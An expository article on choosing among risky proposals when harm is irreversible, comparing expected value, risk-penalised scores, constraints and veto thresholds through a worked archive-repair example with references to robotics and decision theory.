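# Choosing among risky proposals: expected value, risk-adjusted ranking, constrained optimisation and veto thresholds when an action cannot be undone

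## The decision problem: several proposals, one choice, and harm that cannot be undone

Decision theory studies how to choose among actions whose results are uncertain. In one practical problem, a single decision-maker receives several proposals, may carry out at most one, and knows that some could do permanent damage. This decision-maker, the *arbiter*, can be a person, a committee or a program. The arbiter does not write the proposals. Each *proposal* comes with estimates of the good the action would do and the chance that it causes the damage. If the arbiter approves nothing, the *default* follows, which usually means waiting. The default also has risks. For example, a patient whose doctors reject every operation still has the disease.

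Suppose a storage system is failing and holds the only copy of an archive. Permanently losing the archive would count as a loss of 1,000 units, on the scale the arbiter uses for both gains and losses. Four engineers each propose a repair. The more ambitious repairs restore more of the service but put more strain on the disks.

| Proposal | Benefit | Probability of losing the archive |
|---|---|---|
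| A | 100 | 0.08 |
| B | 80 | 0.03 |
| C | 60 | 0.012 |
| D | 30 | 0.002 |
| E (wait) | 0 | 0 |

The benefit column does not account for the archive. If the engineers carry out B, the result is a gain of 80 if the archive survives and a loss of 920 (80 minus 1,000) if they destroy it. Waiting could also lose the archive, since the system is failing, but the example starts with that risk at zero to keep the comparison of the repairs simple.

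A probability is a number between 0, for an event that cannot happen, and 1, for an event that is certain. B's 0.03 means three chances in a hundred. For a routine repair, the engineers could get this figure by counting, if thirty of the last thousand repairs of this type had destroyed the data. For a repair that nobody has tried before, there is nothing to count, so the 0.03 expresses how strongly an engineer expects the loss. The same arithmetic applies to both figures, but trusting the second means relying on the engineer's judgement rather than on a record of past repairs.

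*Expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A coin toss that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 5, although no single toss pays 5. For an action with a guaranteed benefit b and a probability p of a loss L, the expected value is b − pL. The average is a good guide to the total over a long run of similar choices, but it is a less reliable guide for the archive's owner, who has only one archive to lose.

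*Irreversible harm* is a loss that no later action can repair at an acceptable cost. The definition includes cost because a specialist might be able to recover data from wrecked disks, but only for more than the data are worth. Irreversible harm is not always the largest harm. A fire in a warehouse of replaceable goods may cost more than the loss of an irreplaceable archive, but the owner can restock the warehouse. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for software that runs many AI agents, defines the risk of an action as the probability of harm, times its severity, times the extent of what the action touches. It treats reversibility as a separate input to the decision, so an action with some remaining uncertainty may go ahead with a warning if someone can reverse it.

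*Model error* is the gap between the estimates and the truth. Part of it is noise. Several careful engineers might put B's risk at 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, and averaging their answers would bring the arbiter closer to the truth. Another part is bias, which is error in one direction, as when every engineer understates the risk of their own repair. Averaging does not remove bias. The most troublesome error comes from a model of the wrong form. An engineer may calculate the chance that two disks fail together by multiplying their separate chances, which is correct only if the failures are independent. If the disks share a faulty power supply, the true chance is far higher, and more data on single disks will not reveal this. Robot builders meet the same distinction in sensors. Brooks (1985), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, observed that sensors sometimes disagree because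 of ordinary error and sometimes because one is working outside the conditions that suit it, and that often no exact description of those conditions exists.

### Four rules and their answers

Under *greedy selection*, the arbiter takes the proposal with the highest estimated value and does not consider risk separately. Under *risk-adjusted ranking*, the arbiter lowers each proposal's value to account for the spread or bad tail of its outcomes, then takes the proposal with the highest adjusted value. Under *constrained optimisation*, the arbiter takes the proposal with the largest benefit among those that keep a stated measure of risk within a limit. Under a *veto threshold*, the arbiter rejects every proposal whose probability of harm exceeds a fixed level, whatever its benefit, and chooses among the rest.

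Four arbiters can accept every number in the table and still choose four different repairs. An arbiter who considers only benefit chooses A. One who maximises expected value chooses B, which has 50 units against 48 for C. Several risk-adjusted scores rank C first, including one that counts each unit of expected loss twice. A veto threshold of 0.01 rules out A, B and C, making D the best remaining option.

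Greedy selection chooses A if "value" means the benefit alone, and B if it means expected value, which includes the possible loss. Only the second version has serious defenders when the possible loss is this large. Constrained optimisation gives no answer until someone sets the limit. The arbiter chooses B if the probability of loss may not exceed 0.05, C if the limit is 0.02, and D if it is 0.01. In a single choice like this one, such a limit works exactly as a veto does, but the two differ when the limit applies to something else, such as the total risk of a year's decisions.

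B's lead over C disappears if B's true probability of loss is 0.032 instead of 0.030, and C fails the veto because its probability of loss is 0.012 and the limit is 0.010. The engineers would need a record of roughly 12,000 comparable repairs to tell 0.012 from 0.010 with reasonable confidence by counting failures.

### Arbiters in committees, control rooms and robots

In practice, arbiters seldom follow one of these rules in its pure form. In a venture-capital firm, partners bring deals to an investment committee. *Catching outliers*, by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (accepted by the *Journal of Finance* in 2024), documents that committees at major firms approve an early-stage deal if a single partner champions it, but decide later-stage deals by majority vote. The paper's 2020 draft, *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, also reports unanimous voting at the later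 stages. Partners say they use the champion's rule to "catch outliers". In the paper's model, each partner sees a different side of a project, and the champion's rule is best if project values have a heavy enough tail, meaning that a rare project is worth vastly more than a typical one. A fund can lose only what it put in, so the extreme outcomes are gains and the costly mistake is to miss an exceptional deal. The archive's extreme outcome is a loss, so the same reasoning seems to favour letting a single objector stop a proposal.

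In a control room, the proposals are commands to equipment. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) describes a program that screens commands for wireless systems before they take effect. It scores each command by adding 0.3 times its risk class (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8), 0.3 times the staleness of the information behind it, 0.2 times its conflict with other commands and 0.2 times the contention for resources. The designers set the weights and thresholds by hand, and a command must also pass a separate calibrated check. With no conflict or contention, a command in the highest risk class based on fresh information scores 0.24, while one in the lowest class based on completely stale information scores 0.36. That order may well suit a network whose state changes quickly, but the score is not a probability of harm, so a threshold on it does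 not by itself limit how often harm occurs.

Roboticists have worked on the problem since the 1980s. A mobile robot has one set of wheels and several modules that send commands to them, one to avoid obstacles, another to reach a goal and perhaps another to save power. Researchers call the choice among these commands action selection. Brooks gave the example of a robot that inspects railway tracks. Once it hears a train, getting off the track matters more than inspecting the last ten ties. Brooks's subsumption architecture stacked layers of control and had no arbiter. Obstacle avoidance was at the bottom, with wandering above it and exploration above that. A higher layer could suppress a lower layer's output and substitute its own, and if it produced nothing in time, the lower layer carried on. The weakness of this design is that the designer fixes the priorities in advance. Prescott, Redgrave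 and Gurney (1999), in *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates*, reported frequent criticism of this inflexibility and noted that Brooks too had found the scheme harder to design with each added layer.

Winner-take-all selection resolves the conflict by letting only the module with the strongest signal drive the motors. In a version that Jerome Feldman and D. H. Ballard published in 1982, each module compares its signal with all the others and sets its own output to zero if any other is higher. Every module therefore needs a link to every other, which makes n(n − 1) links for n modules. A central switch needs two per module, one in and one out. Ten modules need 90 links in this design and 20 with a central switch. Adding an eleventh module takes 20 more links in this design and two more with the switch.

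Prescott and colleagues used this comparison to argue that large brains, too, have reason to centralise the choice. They proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, act as the selector. These structures refuse movement by default, holding the movement systems under constant inhibition and releasing one winner at a time. In experiments they reviewed, rats could not resist turning toward any touch on their whiskers when researchers blocked this inhibition. Animals with lesions that left the inhibition permanently on made no spontaneous movement toward their surroundings for a day or so. This protected them from every wrong movement, but they would have starved if the experimenters had not fed them by tube.

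Winner-take-all also discards the losing modules' input. In the 1990s, the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, or DAMN, replaced the contest with a vote. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation* page describes a system in which each module votes for actions that serve its objective and against those that do not, and a central arbiter combines the votes. Rosenblatt (1997), in *DAMN*, stressed that the arbiter selects an action rather than averaging commands. If one module commands a left turn to avoid a tree and another commands a right turn, averaging the two could steer the robot into the tree.

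In an invented example of such a vote, a robot's goal lies beyond a tree. The goal-seeking module gives 1.0 to driving straight on and 0.6 to a slight turn either way. The obstacle module gives −1.0 to straight on, 0.5 to left and 0.2 to right. With equal weights the totals are 0 for straight on, 1.1 for left and 0.8 for right, so the robot passes the tree on the left. But other modules can outvote the obstacle module, because its negative score is not a veto. If three more modules each gave 1.0 to straight on and 0 to the turns, the robot would hit the tree unless the designer had given the obstacle module a much larger weight. Similarly, when a score subtracts a finite penalty for risk from benefit, a large enough benefit outweighs the penalty.

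In Rosenblatt (2000), *Optimal selection of uncertain actions by maximizing expected utility*, the modules reported estimates instead of votes. They estimated the utility of possible states, meaning their worth to the robot, together with their uncertainty, and the arbiter combined utilities and probabilities to find the action with the highest expected utility. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, surveyed 84 general designs for programs that perceive, remember and act, and found that most used more than one mechanism to select actions. Some use winner-take-all, a fixed order of priority, or an action's expected contribution to the current goal. A few robots also have reflexes, such as collision avoidance, that bypass selection.

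More recent arbiters add a check that no amount of benefit can outweigh. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024) describe an arbiter that sorts the applicable options by preference, tests them in that order and executes the first that passes. They tested it in a driving simulation with a lane-change module they had deliberately made too optimistic. Without the check, the arbiter selected a lane change at 1.9 seconds, and the car collided with a fast vehicle behind it at 5.3 seconds. With the check, the arbiter compared the car's emergency path with the space the other vehicle could occupy in the worst case, found an overlap, and kept the car in its lane. Because the team built the scenario by hand and planted the error, the result shows that the check can catch this kind of mistake, but not how often it would miss one. They write that safety now depends primarily on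 the assumptions behind the check. If no option passes, the car makes an emergency stop, which is exempt from checking. Some action has to be exempt so that the arbiter always has one available, but stopping dead in fast traffic can be dangerous.

*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) describes a planner that first removes actions that fail tests of consent, authority, data quality and risk, then ranks the rest. Ranking first and testing afterwards would lead to the same choice, the best option that passes, if the tests and the ranking were the same.

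### What divides the rules

Much of the disagreement among the rules is about how far the arbiter can trust the estimates after using them to choose. An arbiter who picks the proposal with the best estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too favourable, even if each estimate is right on average. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. A veto threshold has the same problem, because a repair is more likely to pass if an engineer has underestimated its risk.

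A more serious problem is that the harm may be impossible to estimate. If the engineers do not understand how a repair might destroy the archive, the difference between 0.03 and 0.012 may mean very little. That counts against fine calculations of expected value and also against a threshold at 0.01, which needs an accurate figure for every proposal near it.

People who agree on the figures can still disagree about how to treat irreversibility. A defender of expected value can say that the 1,000 units already include everything bad about losing the archive, including its permanence. Critics answer that a permanent loss also removes choices the arbiter could have made later with better information, and that a long-run average is little help to someone whom the first loss puts out of business. Waiting preserves those choices as long as the disks keep working.

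The table also describes only one decision. An arbiter who faces a similar table every week takes on a new risk each time, and a threshold that looks strict for a single repair does not limit the total risk across repairs.

The proposals also change once the engineers know the rule. With a veto at 0.01, the engineer behind C has a motive to look for a calculation that gives 0.009, or to split the repair into two steps that each pass. Under expected value, engineers also have a motive to overstate the benefit, because ten extra units of claimed benefit raise a proposal's value as much as taking 0.01 off its stated risk.

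## Choosing the proposal with the highest expected value

Greedy selection can mean ranking proposals by benefit alone or by expected value, and the two rankings of the archive repairs differ sharply. The expected loss in the table is 1,000 units times the probability of losing the archive.

| Proposal | Benefit | Expected loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 80 | 30 | 50 |
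| C | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| D | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| E (wait) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An arbiter who ranks by benefit alone picks A, which has the lowest expected value of the four repairs, and would still pick it if its risk of harm were one in two. Ranking by benefit is safe only when all the proposals carry about the same risk. Defenders of expected value claim that once the arbiter has assigned a value to the harm, they don't need to account for risk in any other way.

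### The case from consistent preferences

Long-run arguments are of little use to an owner with one archive, and they have lost some popularity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a defence that applies to a single choice. They set four conditions on a person's preferences among lotteries, which are options whose possible results have known probabilities.

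*Completeness* requires that, for any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. *Transitivity* requires that if B is at least as good as C, and C at least as good as D, then B is at least as good as D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the usual defence of transitivity, which is that someone who prefers B to C, C to D and D to B would pay a little for each swap and end up back where they started with less money.

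*Continuity* requires that, for any three results ranked from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. No result is therefore so bad that the person would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance. *Independence* requires that adding the same possibility to both options does not change which one the person prefers. Suppose the arbiter prefers B to C, and a coin toss will decide whether any repair goes ahead. The arbiter should then prefer "B if heads" to "C if heads", because tails brings the same result either way.

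Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions exactly when each outcome can be assigned a number, its *utility*, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine these numbers except for the choice of zero and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The theorem doesn't specify what the arbiter should value, but an arbiter whose choices fit no expected-utility ranking has broken at least one of the conditions. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. He showed that preferences satisfying a longer list of conditions determine both the person's utilities and their degrees of belief.

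The arbiter can use the same reasoning to set a figure like 1,000, by asking what risk of losing the archive would make a repair with a benefit of 100 exactly as good as waiting. If the answer is one in ten, the archive's value is 100 divided by 0.1, or 1,000. If the answer is one in fifty, the value is 5,000 and D becomes the best repair.

The economist Maurice Allais published a famous counterexample to independence in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Here many people choose the $2,500 lottery. Yet the second pair of options is the first pair with $2,400 removed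 from the same 66 tickets in each option. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, the first preference implies that 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 is more than 0.33 times the utility of $2,500, and the second implies that it is less.

One reply is that winning nothing feels worse after turning down a certain $2,400, so the description of that outcome should include the regret. This makes the preferences consistent, but if theorists can redescribe outcomes freely, they can make almost any behaviour consistent, and the theory rules out almost nothing. Peter Hammond's reply is more persuasive for an arbiter who acts in stages. Hammond showed that only someone who maximises expected utility can count on following through any plan that looks best at the outset. Others will sometimes want to change course at a later step. Some critics answer that a resolute person can stick to the plan anyway.

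### Putting the fear of loss into the price

Someone who maximises expected utility can still be averse to risk. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe the standard account of risk aversion, in which each extra unit of gain adds less utility than the one before. For example, a person with $10,000 whose utility is the square root of their wealth starts with a utility of 100. A coin toss that wins $7,000 or loses $6,000 would raise their average wealth by $500 but lower their average utility to about 97, so they refuse. They would accept only if the prize were at least about $8,700. The calculation needs no separate penalty for risk, because each dollar lost lowers utility by more than each dollar won raises it.

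The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* makes the same point about moral choices. An outcome with twice as much welfare need not have twice the utility, so even a utilitarian can be risk-averse within expected utility theory.

For the archive, this means that the 1,000 should already include the owner's dread of losing it. Counting each unit of expected loss twice, which puts C first, has the same effect as valuing the archive at 2,000. A defender of expected value would say that if the owner really values it at 2,000, the arbiter should write 2,000 in the table, and if the true value is 1,000, choosing C over B gives up two units of expected value for nothing. Each of the five options is best at some value of the archive: A below 400, B from 400 to about 1,111, C from there to 3,000, D from 3,000 to 15,000, and waiting above that. Critics object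 that how bad an outcome is and how willing someone is to gamble are separate matters, and that one number cannot express both.

B leads C so narrowly that slightly underestimating B's risk could make it the wrong choice, but the arbiter would then lose little expected value. If B's true risk is 0.033, its expected value is 47, only one unit below C's. The loss grows with the size of the error. If the true risk is 0.06, B's expected value is 20, which is 28 below C's. The optimizer's curse makes underestimates of risk more likely for whichever proposal ranks first.

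### A threshold that moves with the benefit

Expected value also implies a limit on acceptable risk. With benefit b, probability of loss p and loss L, a repair beats waiting when b − pL is greater than zero, which is the same as

p < b / L.

With L at 1,000, the limit is 0.10 for A, 0.08 for B, 0.06 for C and 0.03 for D, and all four repairs pass. A fixed veto at 0.01 matches this limit only for a repair with a benefit of 10. The veto is stricter than expected value for larger benefits and more lenient for smaller ones. For example, a repair with a benefit of 5 and a risk of 0.006 would pass the veto, although its expected value is −1.

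A proposal that meets the limit is better than waiting, but it may not be the best one available. To compare two repairs, the arbiter divides the extra benefit by the extra risk. B offers 20 more units than C for 0.018 more risk, or about 1,111 units per unit of probability. The archive requires 1,000, so the extra risk is just worth taking.

The limit rises if the disks could also fail permanently while the arbiter waits. If the probability of that is q, waiting is worth −qL, and a repair is better when p < q + b / L. With q at 0.02, B would be acceptable at any risk below 0.10. This formula omits the value of what the arbiter could learn by waiting, which can be large when the alternative cannot be undone.

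### Why free information cannot hurt

Frank Jackson's example of a doctor, Jill, shows how information affects the choice under this rule. Jill can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it but not cure it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral decisions assigns 100 to a full cure, 90 to relief and −100 to death. Drugs B and C therefore each have an expected utility of zero, compared with 90 for drug A. Jill should prescribe A even though she knows that one of the others would be better. B would become the better choice only if she were more than 95% sure that it was the cure.

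If a free test could identify the cure, Jill could expect 100 instead of 90. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such a test never lowers the expected utility of someone who follows this rule. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces versions of the argument to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Savage's 1954 book.

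The proof compares the expected value of choosing with and without the test. Without the test, the arbiter must take the same action whatever the result would have been, so the best available expected value is the highest average any single action offers. The test lets the arbiter choose the best action for each result, and the expected value is then the average of those best values. This cannot be lower, because the arbiter can always ignore the result and act as before. It is strictly higher unless one action is best for every result.

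Suppose a diagnostic could reveal for certain whether repair B would destroy the archive, but gave no information about the other repairs. With probability 0.97 the arbiter would learn that B was safe and carry it out, gaining 80. Otherwise the arbiter would choose C, worth 48. The average is 0.97 × 80 + 0.03 × 48, or about 79, compared with 50 for choosing B untested. The diagnostic therefore adds about 29 units of expected value, and the arbiter should run it if doing so sacrifices less than that.

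Good's result depends on the information being free and on learning it not changing the outcomes. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the case of a reader who would rather not know how a crime novel ends before choosing whether to read it. A diagnostic that puts heavy strain on the failing disks would also change the outcomes. The guarantee is relative to the arbiter's own probabilities, so a test that the arbiter misreads can still lead to a worse choice. If the arbiter must keep the probability of harm under a cap, the guarantee can fail altogether.

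### When nobody can agree on a price

All this assumes that the loss can be valued in the same units as the gains. The owners of an archive may have no idea how many hours of restored service the archive is worth, and many philosophers think that people can leave such comparisons open without being irrational. If the owners do leave the comparison open, their preferences violate Completeness.

Defenders of expected value often don't need an exact price. Suppose the owners agree only that the price is between 800 and 1,500. Throughout that range, B is better than A and C is better than D. The owners can therefore rule out repairs A and D, as well as waiting, and need only choose between B and C. A defender can add that a choice implies a price even if nobody names one. An arbiter who picks D over C acts as if the archive were worth at least 3,000, and one who rejects both acts as if it were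 worth at least 15,000. But a choice that someone had to make is weak evidence of what they think the archive is worth.

Others say that some losses are infinitely bad. Barrington (2022) explains in *Deontological decision theory* that, if this is taken literally, every act with any chance of such a loss has the same expected value, minus infinity. The arbiter could then no longer use expected value to distinguish A's risk of 0.08 from D's 0.002, and if waiting had any risk, all five options would tie.

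A *lexical* ordering avoids the tie. The arbiter compares proposals on the probability of the grave harm and considers benefit only when those probabilities are equal. This violates Continuity, and it means that no benefit, however large, could justify an extra one-in-a-billion chance of losing the archive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, yet would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches nonetheless defend lexical utilities as a way to make the precautionary principle exact, and the approach may suit an arbiter with little information. For the archive, the arbiter would choose to wait whenever the default was safe, and would choose the lowest-risk repair whenever every repair was safer than waiting.

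### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The archive's owner can lose at most 1,000 units. Other harms, such as deaths, have no obvious upper limit, so a very unlikely outcome can determine the decision. Suppose someone suggests that repair D has one chance in a billion of setting off failures elsewhere, with a loss of a trillion units. That adds 1,000 to D's expected loss and takes its value from 28 to −972. If the same claim were made about waiting, every repair in the table would look urgent. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Barrington retells, a mugger exploits the rule. The victim states how likely the mugger is to keep a promise, and the mugger promises a reward large enough to make up for the odds.

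Beckstead and Thomas show that other theories share the difficulty with expected value. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999 squared, and so on. Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by almost ten, but after 50,000 trades the chance of getting anything is below one in 10²¹. Any theory must either recommend some gambles like this, reject an arbitrarily large improvement to avoid a slight fall in probability, or give up transitivity. They call the first kind of theory reckless and the second timid. Expected utility theory is reckless about gains if utility has no upper limit, and about losses if it has no lower limit.

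One response is to bound utility. A bound is natural for money, since a second billion does less for its owner than the first, but much less natural for lives, because the hundredth death is no less bad for coming after 99 others. A bound also produces odd choices between outcomes close to the worst possible utility. Suppose that the worst possible utility is −1,000,000 and a particular disaster already scores −999,000. The arbiter would prefer a 0.0100 chance of a disaster a billion times larger to a 0.0101 chance of this one, because the expected losses are at most 10,000 and about 10,090 respectively. Beckstead and Thomas find this risk-seeking among terrible outcomes especially hard to accept.

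The other option is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. Barrington shows that the decision then depends heavily on how someone divides up the possibilities. Two commanders each want to test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of hitting a building full of civilians, and both ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.003. Boris's missile could hit only one building, with 100 people in it. That risk is above the cut-off, so he may not fire. Doris's missile could hit either of two buildings, with 99 and 101 people, and the probability is 0.002 for each. She ignores both possibilities and fires. By dividing the outcomes finely enough, a commander could ignore a risk of any size.

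Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix called *tail discounting*. The arbiter orders the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed share of probability at each end, except to break ties. Doris could no longer fire, because her two bad outcomes are next to each other in this order and their combined probability exceeds the cut-off. But the arbiter would still accept an enormous harm with a probability just under the cut-off to avoid a trivial harm with a probability just over it.

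Leaving utility unbounded and counting every probability also causes problems. The St Petersburg gamble gives 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each term adds one unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite and the gamble ranks above every prize it could give. Someone maximising expected utility would therefore give back any prize they had just won for another play.

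Bounds and cut-offs seem to have worse drawbacks for an arbiter whose main concern is harm, since both can make the arbiter careless about the largest disasters. Without them, the arbiter has to judge the one-in-a-billion story on its merits. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that people who distrust such figures may in practice be doubting the evidence, which is reasonable. An engineer who writes down 0.000000001 has almost certainly not measured it, and the true figure could be a thousand times larger or smaller.

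## Ranking proposals by a score that penalises risk

One lottery pays 50 for certain. Another pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, so its average prize is also 50. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, observe that most people prefer the certain 50. An expected-utility theorist would explain this by saying that each extra unit is worth less to these people than the one before. Defenders of risk-adjusted ranking think this explanation is often wrong, because someone can value every unit equally and still dislike having most of a lottery's value depend on one unlikely result.

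On this view, the archive's owner can agree that it is worth 1,000 and still prefer C to B, because B is two and a half times as likely to destroy it. Four formulas for this preference are commonly used or discussed, and they do not all rank the same repair first.

### Subtracting a multiple of the variance

The best-known formula comes from finance. In 1952 Markowitz, in *Portfolio Selection*, rejected the rule that investors should simply maximise expected return. He considered instead a rule that treats return as desirable and its variance as undesirable. *Variance* is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. The score is

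mean − λ × variance,

where λ sets how strongly the arbiter dislikes spread. For a repair that loses L with probability p, the variance is L²p(1 − p). B's variance is therefore 1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 29,100. With λ at 0.001, B loses 29.1 of its 50 units and scores 20.9. C loses 11.9 and scores 36.1, the highest of the five options.

*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) derives this score from three simple conditions, including that the values of independent gambles add together and that widening the spread around the same mean never makes a gamble better. Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, defended the score more modestly, arguing that an investor can come close to maximising expected utility by choosing carefully among the portfolios with the best mean for their variance. He called it a common mistake to think that this works only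 if returns follow a bell curve or utility is quadratic.

### Exponential utility

In 1972 Ronald Howard and James Matheson published *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, which applied a different score to chains of decisions. For an outcome X and an aversion to risk γ, the score is

−(1/γ) ln E[e^(−γX)],

where E is the average over the possible outcomes and ln is the natural logarithm. The quantity e^(−γX) grows very quickly as outcomes get worse, so bad outcomes dominate the average. The logarithm then converts the result back into the original units. The final figure is the certain amount that the arbiter would accept in exchange for the gamble. Mathematicians call this the *entropic* score.

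For the archive, the score simplifies to b − (1/γ) ln(1 + p(e^(γL) − 1)). With γ at 0.001, the penalty for C is 1,000 × ln(1 + 0.012 × 1.718), or 20.4, so C scores 39.6. B scores 29.7 and D scores 26.6.

When γ is small, the entropic score is roughly the mean minus γ/2 times the variance, so a variance penalty of 0.001 corresponds to a γ of 0.002. At that γ, D scores 23.7 and C scores 23.1, although C leads D by ten units under the variance penalty. The approximation fails because the archive's outcomes are so far apart. Variance also doesn't distinguish gains from losses. A repair with a 0.012 chance of an extra 1,000 units has the same variance as C, but the entropic score penalises the rare loss far more than the rare gain.

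The entropic score is a form of expected utility, so an arbiter who uses it can accept all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Its distinguishing feature is that the arbiter's caution does not depend on wealth. Adding 500 to every outcome raises every score by 500 and leaves the order unchanged. Only exponential or linear utility behaves this way, a result that *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) traces to Bruno de Finetti's work of 1931. As γ approaches zero, the score approaches expected value. As γ grows without limit, only each proposal's worst possible outcome counts, and waiting ranks first because every repair could destroy the archive.

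### Value at risk and the average of the worst cases

Banks often look only at the bad end of the range of outcomes. *Value at risk* at 5% is the smallest amount of capital that keeps the probability of a shortfall at or below 5%. Repair A needs 900 units, because it destroys the archive in 8% of cases. B destroys the archive in only 3%, so it needs no capital and has 80 units to spare. An arbiter who ranked by this measure would choose B and credit it with its full benefit, even if the archive were worth a billion, because the measure leaves out any harm rarer than the cut-off. Föllmer and Weber described value at risk as the industry standard in 2015, but warned that it can miss very large losses beyond its threshold.

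*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average outcome in a stated worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. B's worst 5% consists of the 3% of cases in which the archive is lost, at −920, and another 2% in which the repair succeeds, at 80, so its CVaR is −520. An early definition assumed that outcomes vary smoothly, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extended it to jumps like the one between −920 and 80. A's CVaR is −900, C's is −180, D's is −10 and waiting's is 0, so an arbiter who used CVaR alone would wait.

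Arbiters can also combine CVaR with the mean. A weight of 10% on CVaR and 90% on the mean ranks C first, and equal weights rank D first. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) uses CVaR as a limit rather than as part of a score.

CVaR became practical largely because of Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), who showed in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* how to calculate it without first finding the value at risk. For any trial threshold t, the formula adds t to the average excess of the loss over t, divided by the tail's share, here 0.05. The smallest result over all values of t is the CVaR, stated as a loss. For C, the best t is −60, because C usually gains 60. The loss exceeds t by 1,000 with probability 0.012, so the average excess is 12 and the CVaR is −60 + 12/0.05, or 180. With a finite list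 of scenarios, finding the best portfolio becomes a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) describe CVaR as a widely adopted standard in mathematical optimisation and finance.

Rockafellar and Uryasev also proved that minimising variance, value at risk or CVaR gives the same portfolio if losses are normally distributed and the investor's minimum-return requirement is binding. The choice among these measures therefore matters most when outcomes are lopsided, as they are for the archive.

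For a repair with a risk of at most 0.05, the CVaR is b − 20,000p. This equals the repair's expected value if the archive were worth 20,000, and waiting is the best option whenever the archive is worth more than 15,000. The formula can also be read as a worst case over models. Föllmer and Weber show that CVaR at 5% equals the lowest average obtainable by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 20. For B, this raises the risk from 0.03 to 0.6, so the score is 80 − 600 = −520. Above a risk of 0.05, the score no longer depends on the probability, so A would score −900 whether its risk were 0.08 or 0.8.

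### Buchak's weighted probabilities

The philosopher Lara Buchak defended risk aversion in a 2013 book. Her *risk-weighted expected utility* combines a person's utilities and probabilities with a risk function r, which determines how much a chance of doing better counts. It starts with the worst outcome's utility and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, reports Buchak's illustration with r(p) = p². A coin toss for 10 or nothing is then worth 0.5² × 10, or 2.5, instead of 5.

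For B, the calculation starts at −920 and adds 0.97² × 1,000, giving 20.9. This matches B's variance score, and the results for the other repairs match too. Beyond the expected loss, Buchak's rule subtracts Lp(1 − p) and the variance score subtracts λL²p(1 − p), so the two agree when λL is 1, as it happens to be here. If the archive were worth 2,000, B would score −38 under Buchak's rule and −96 under the variance penalty.

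| Proposal | Expected value | Variance penalty at 0.001, or Buchak with squared probabilities | Entropic, γ = 0.001 | Entropic, γ = 0.002 | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −53.6 | −28.8 | −106.4 | −900 |
| B | 50 | 20.9 | 29.7 | −7.7 | −520 |
| C | 48 | 36.1 | 39.6 | 23.1 | −180 |
| D | 28 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 23.7 | −10 |
| E (wait) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Squaring gives a loss with probability p a weight of 2p − p², which is nearly 2p when p is small. A defender of expected utility can therefore reply that Buchak's rule adds little here, because valuing the archive at 2,000 gives almost the same scores without giving up the independence axiom.

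Buchak answers that utility measures only how much someone wants an outcome, while the risk function measures how far they will accept a worse worst case to get a better best case. Buchak thinks a reasonable person may care that one option in the first of Allais's two choices is certain, even though this violates independence. With utility equal to dollars and r(p) = p^1.2, the certain $2,400 beats a lottery worth about $2,398. In the second choice, the $2,500 lottery scores about 661 and the other lottery about 658. Buchak's rule therefore allows both of the choices that many people make.

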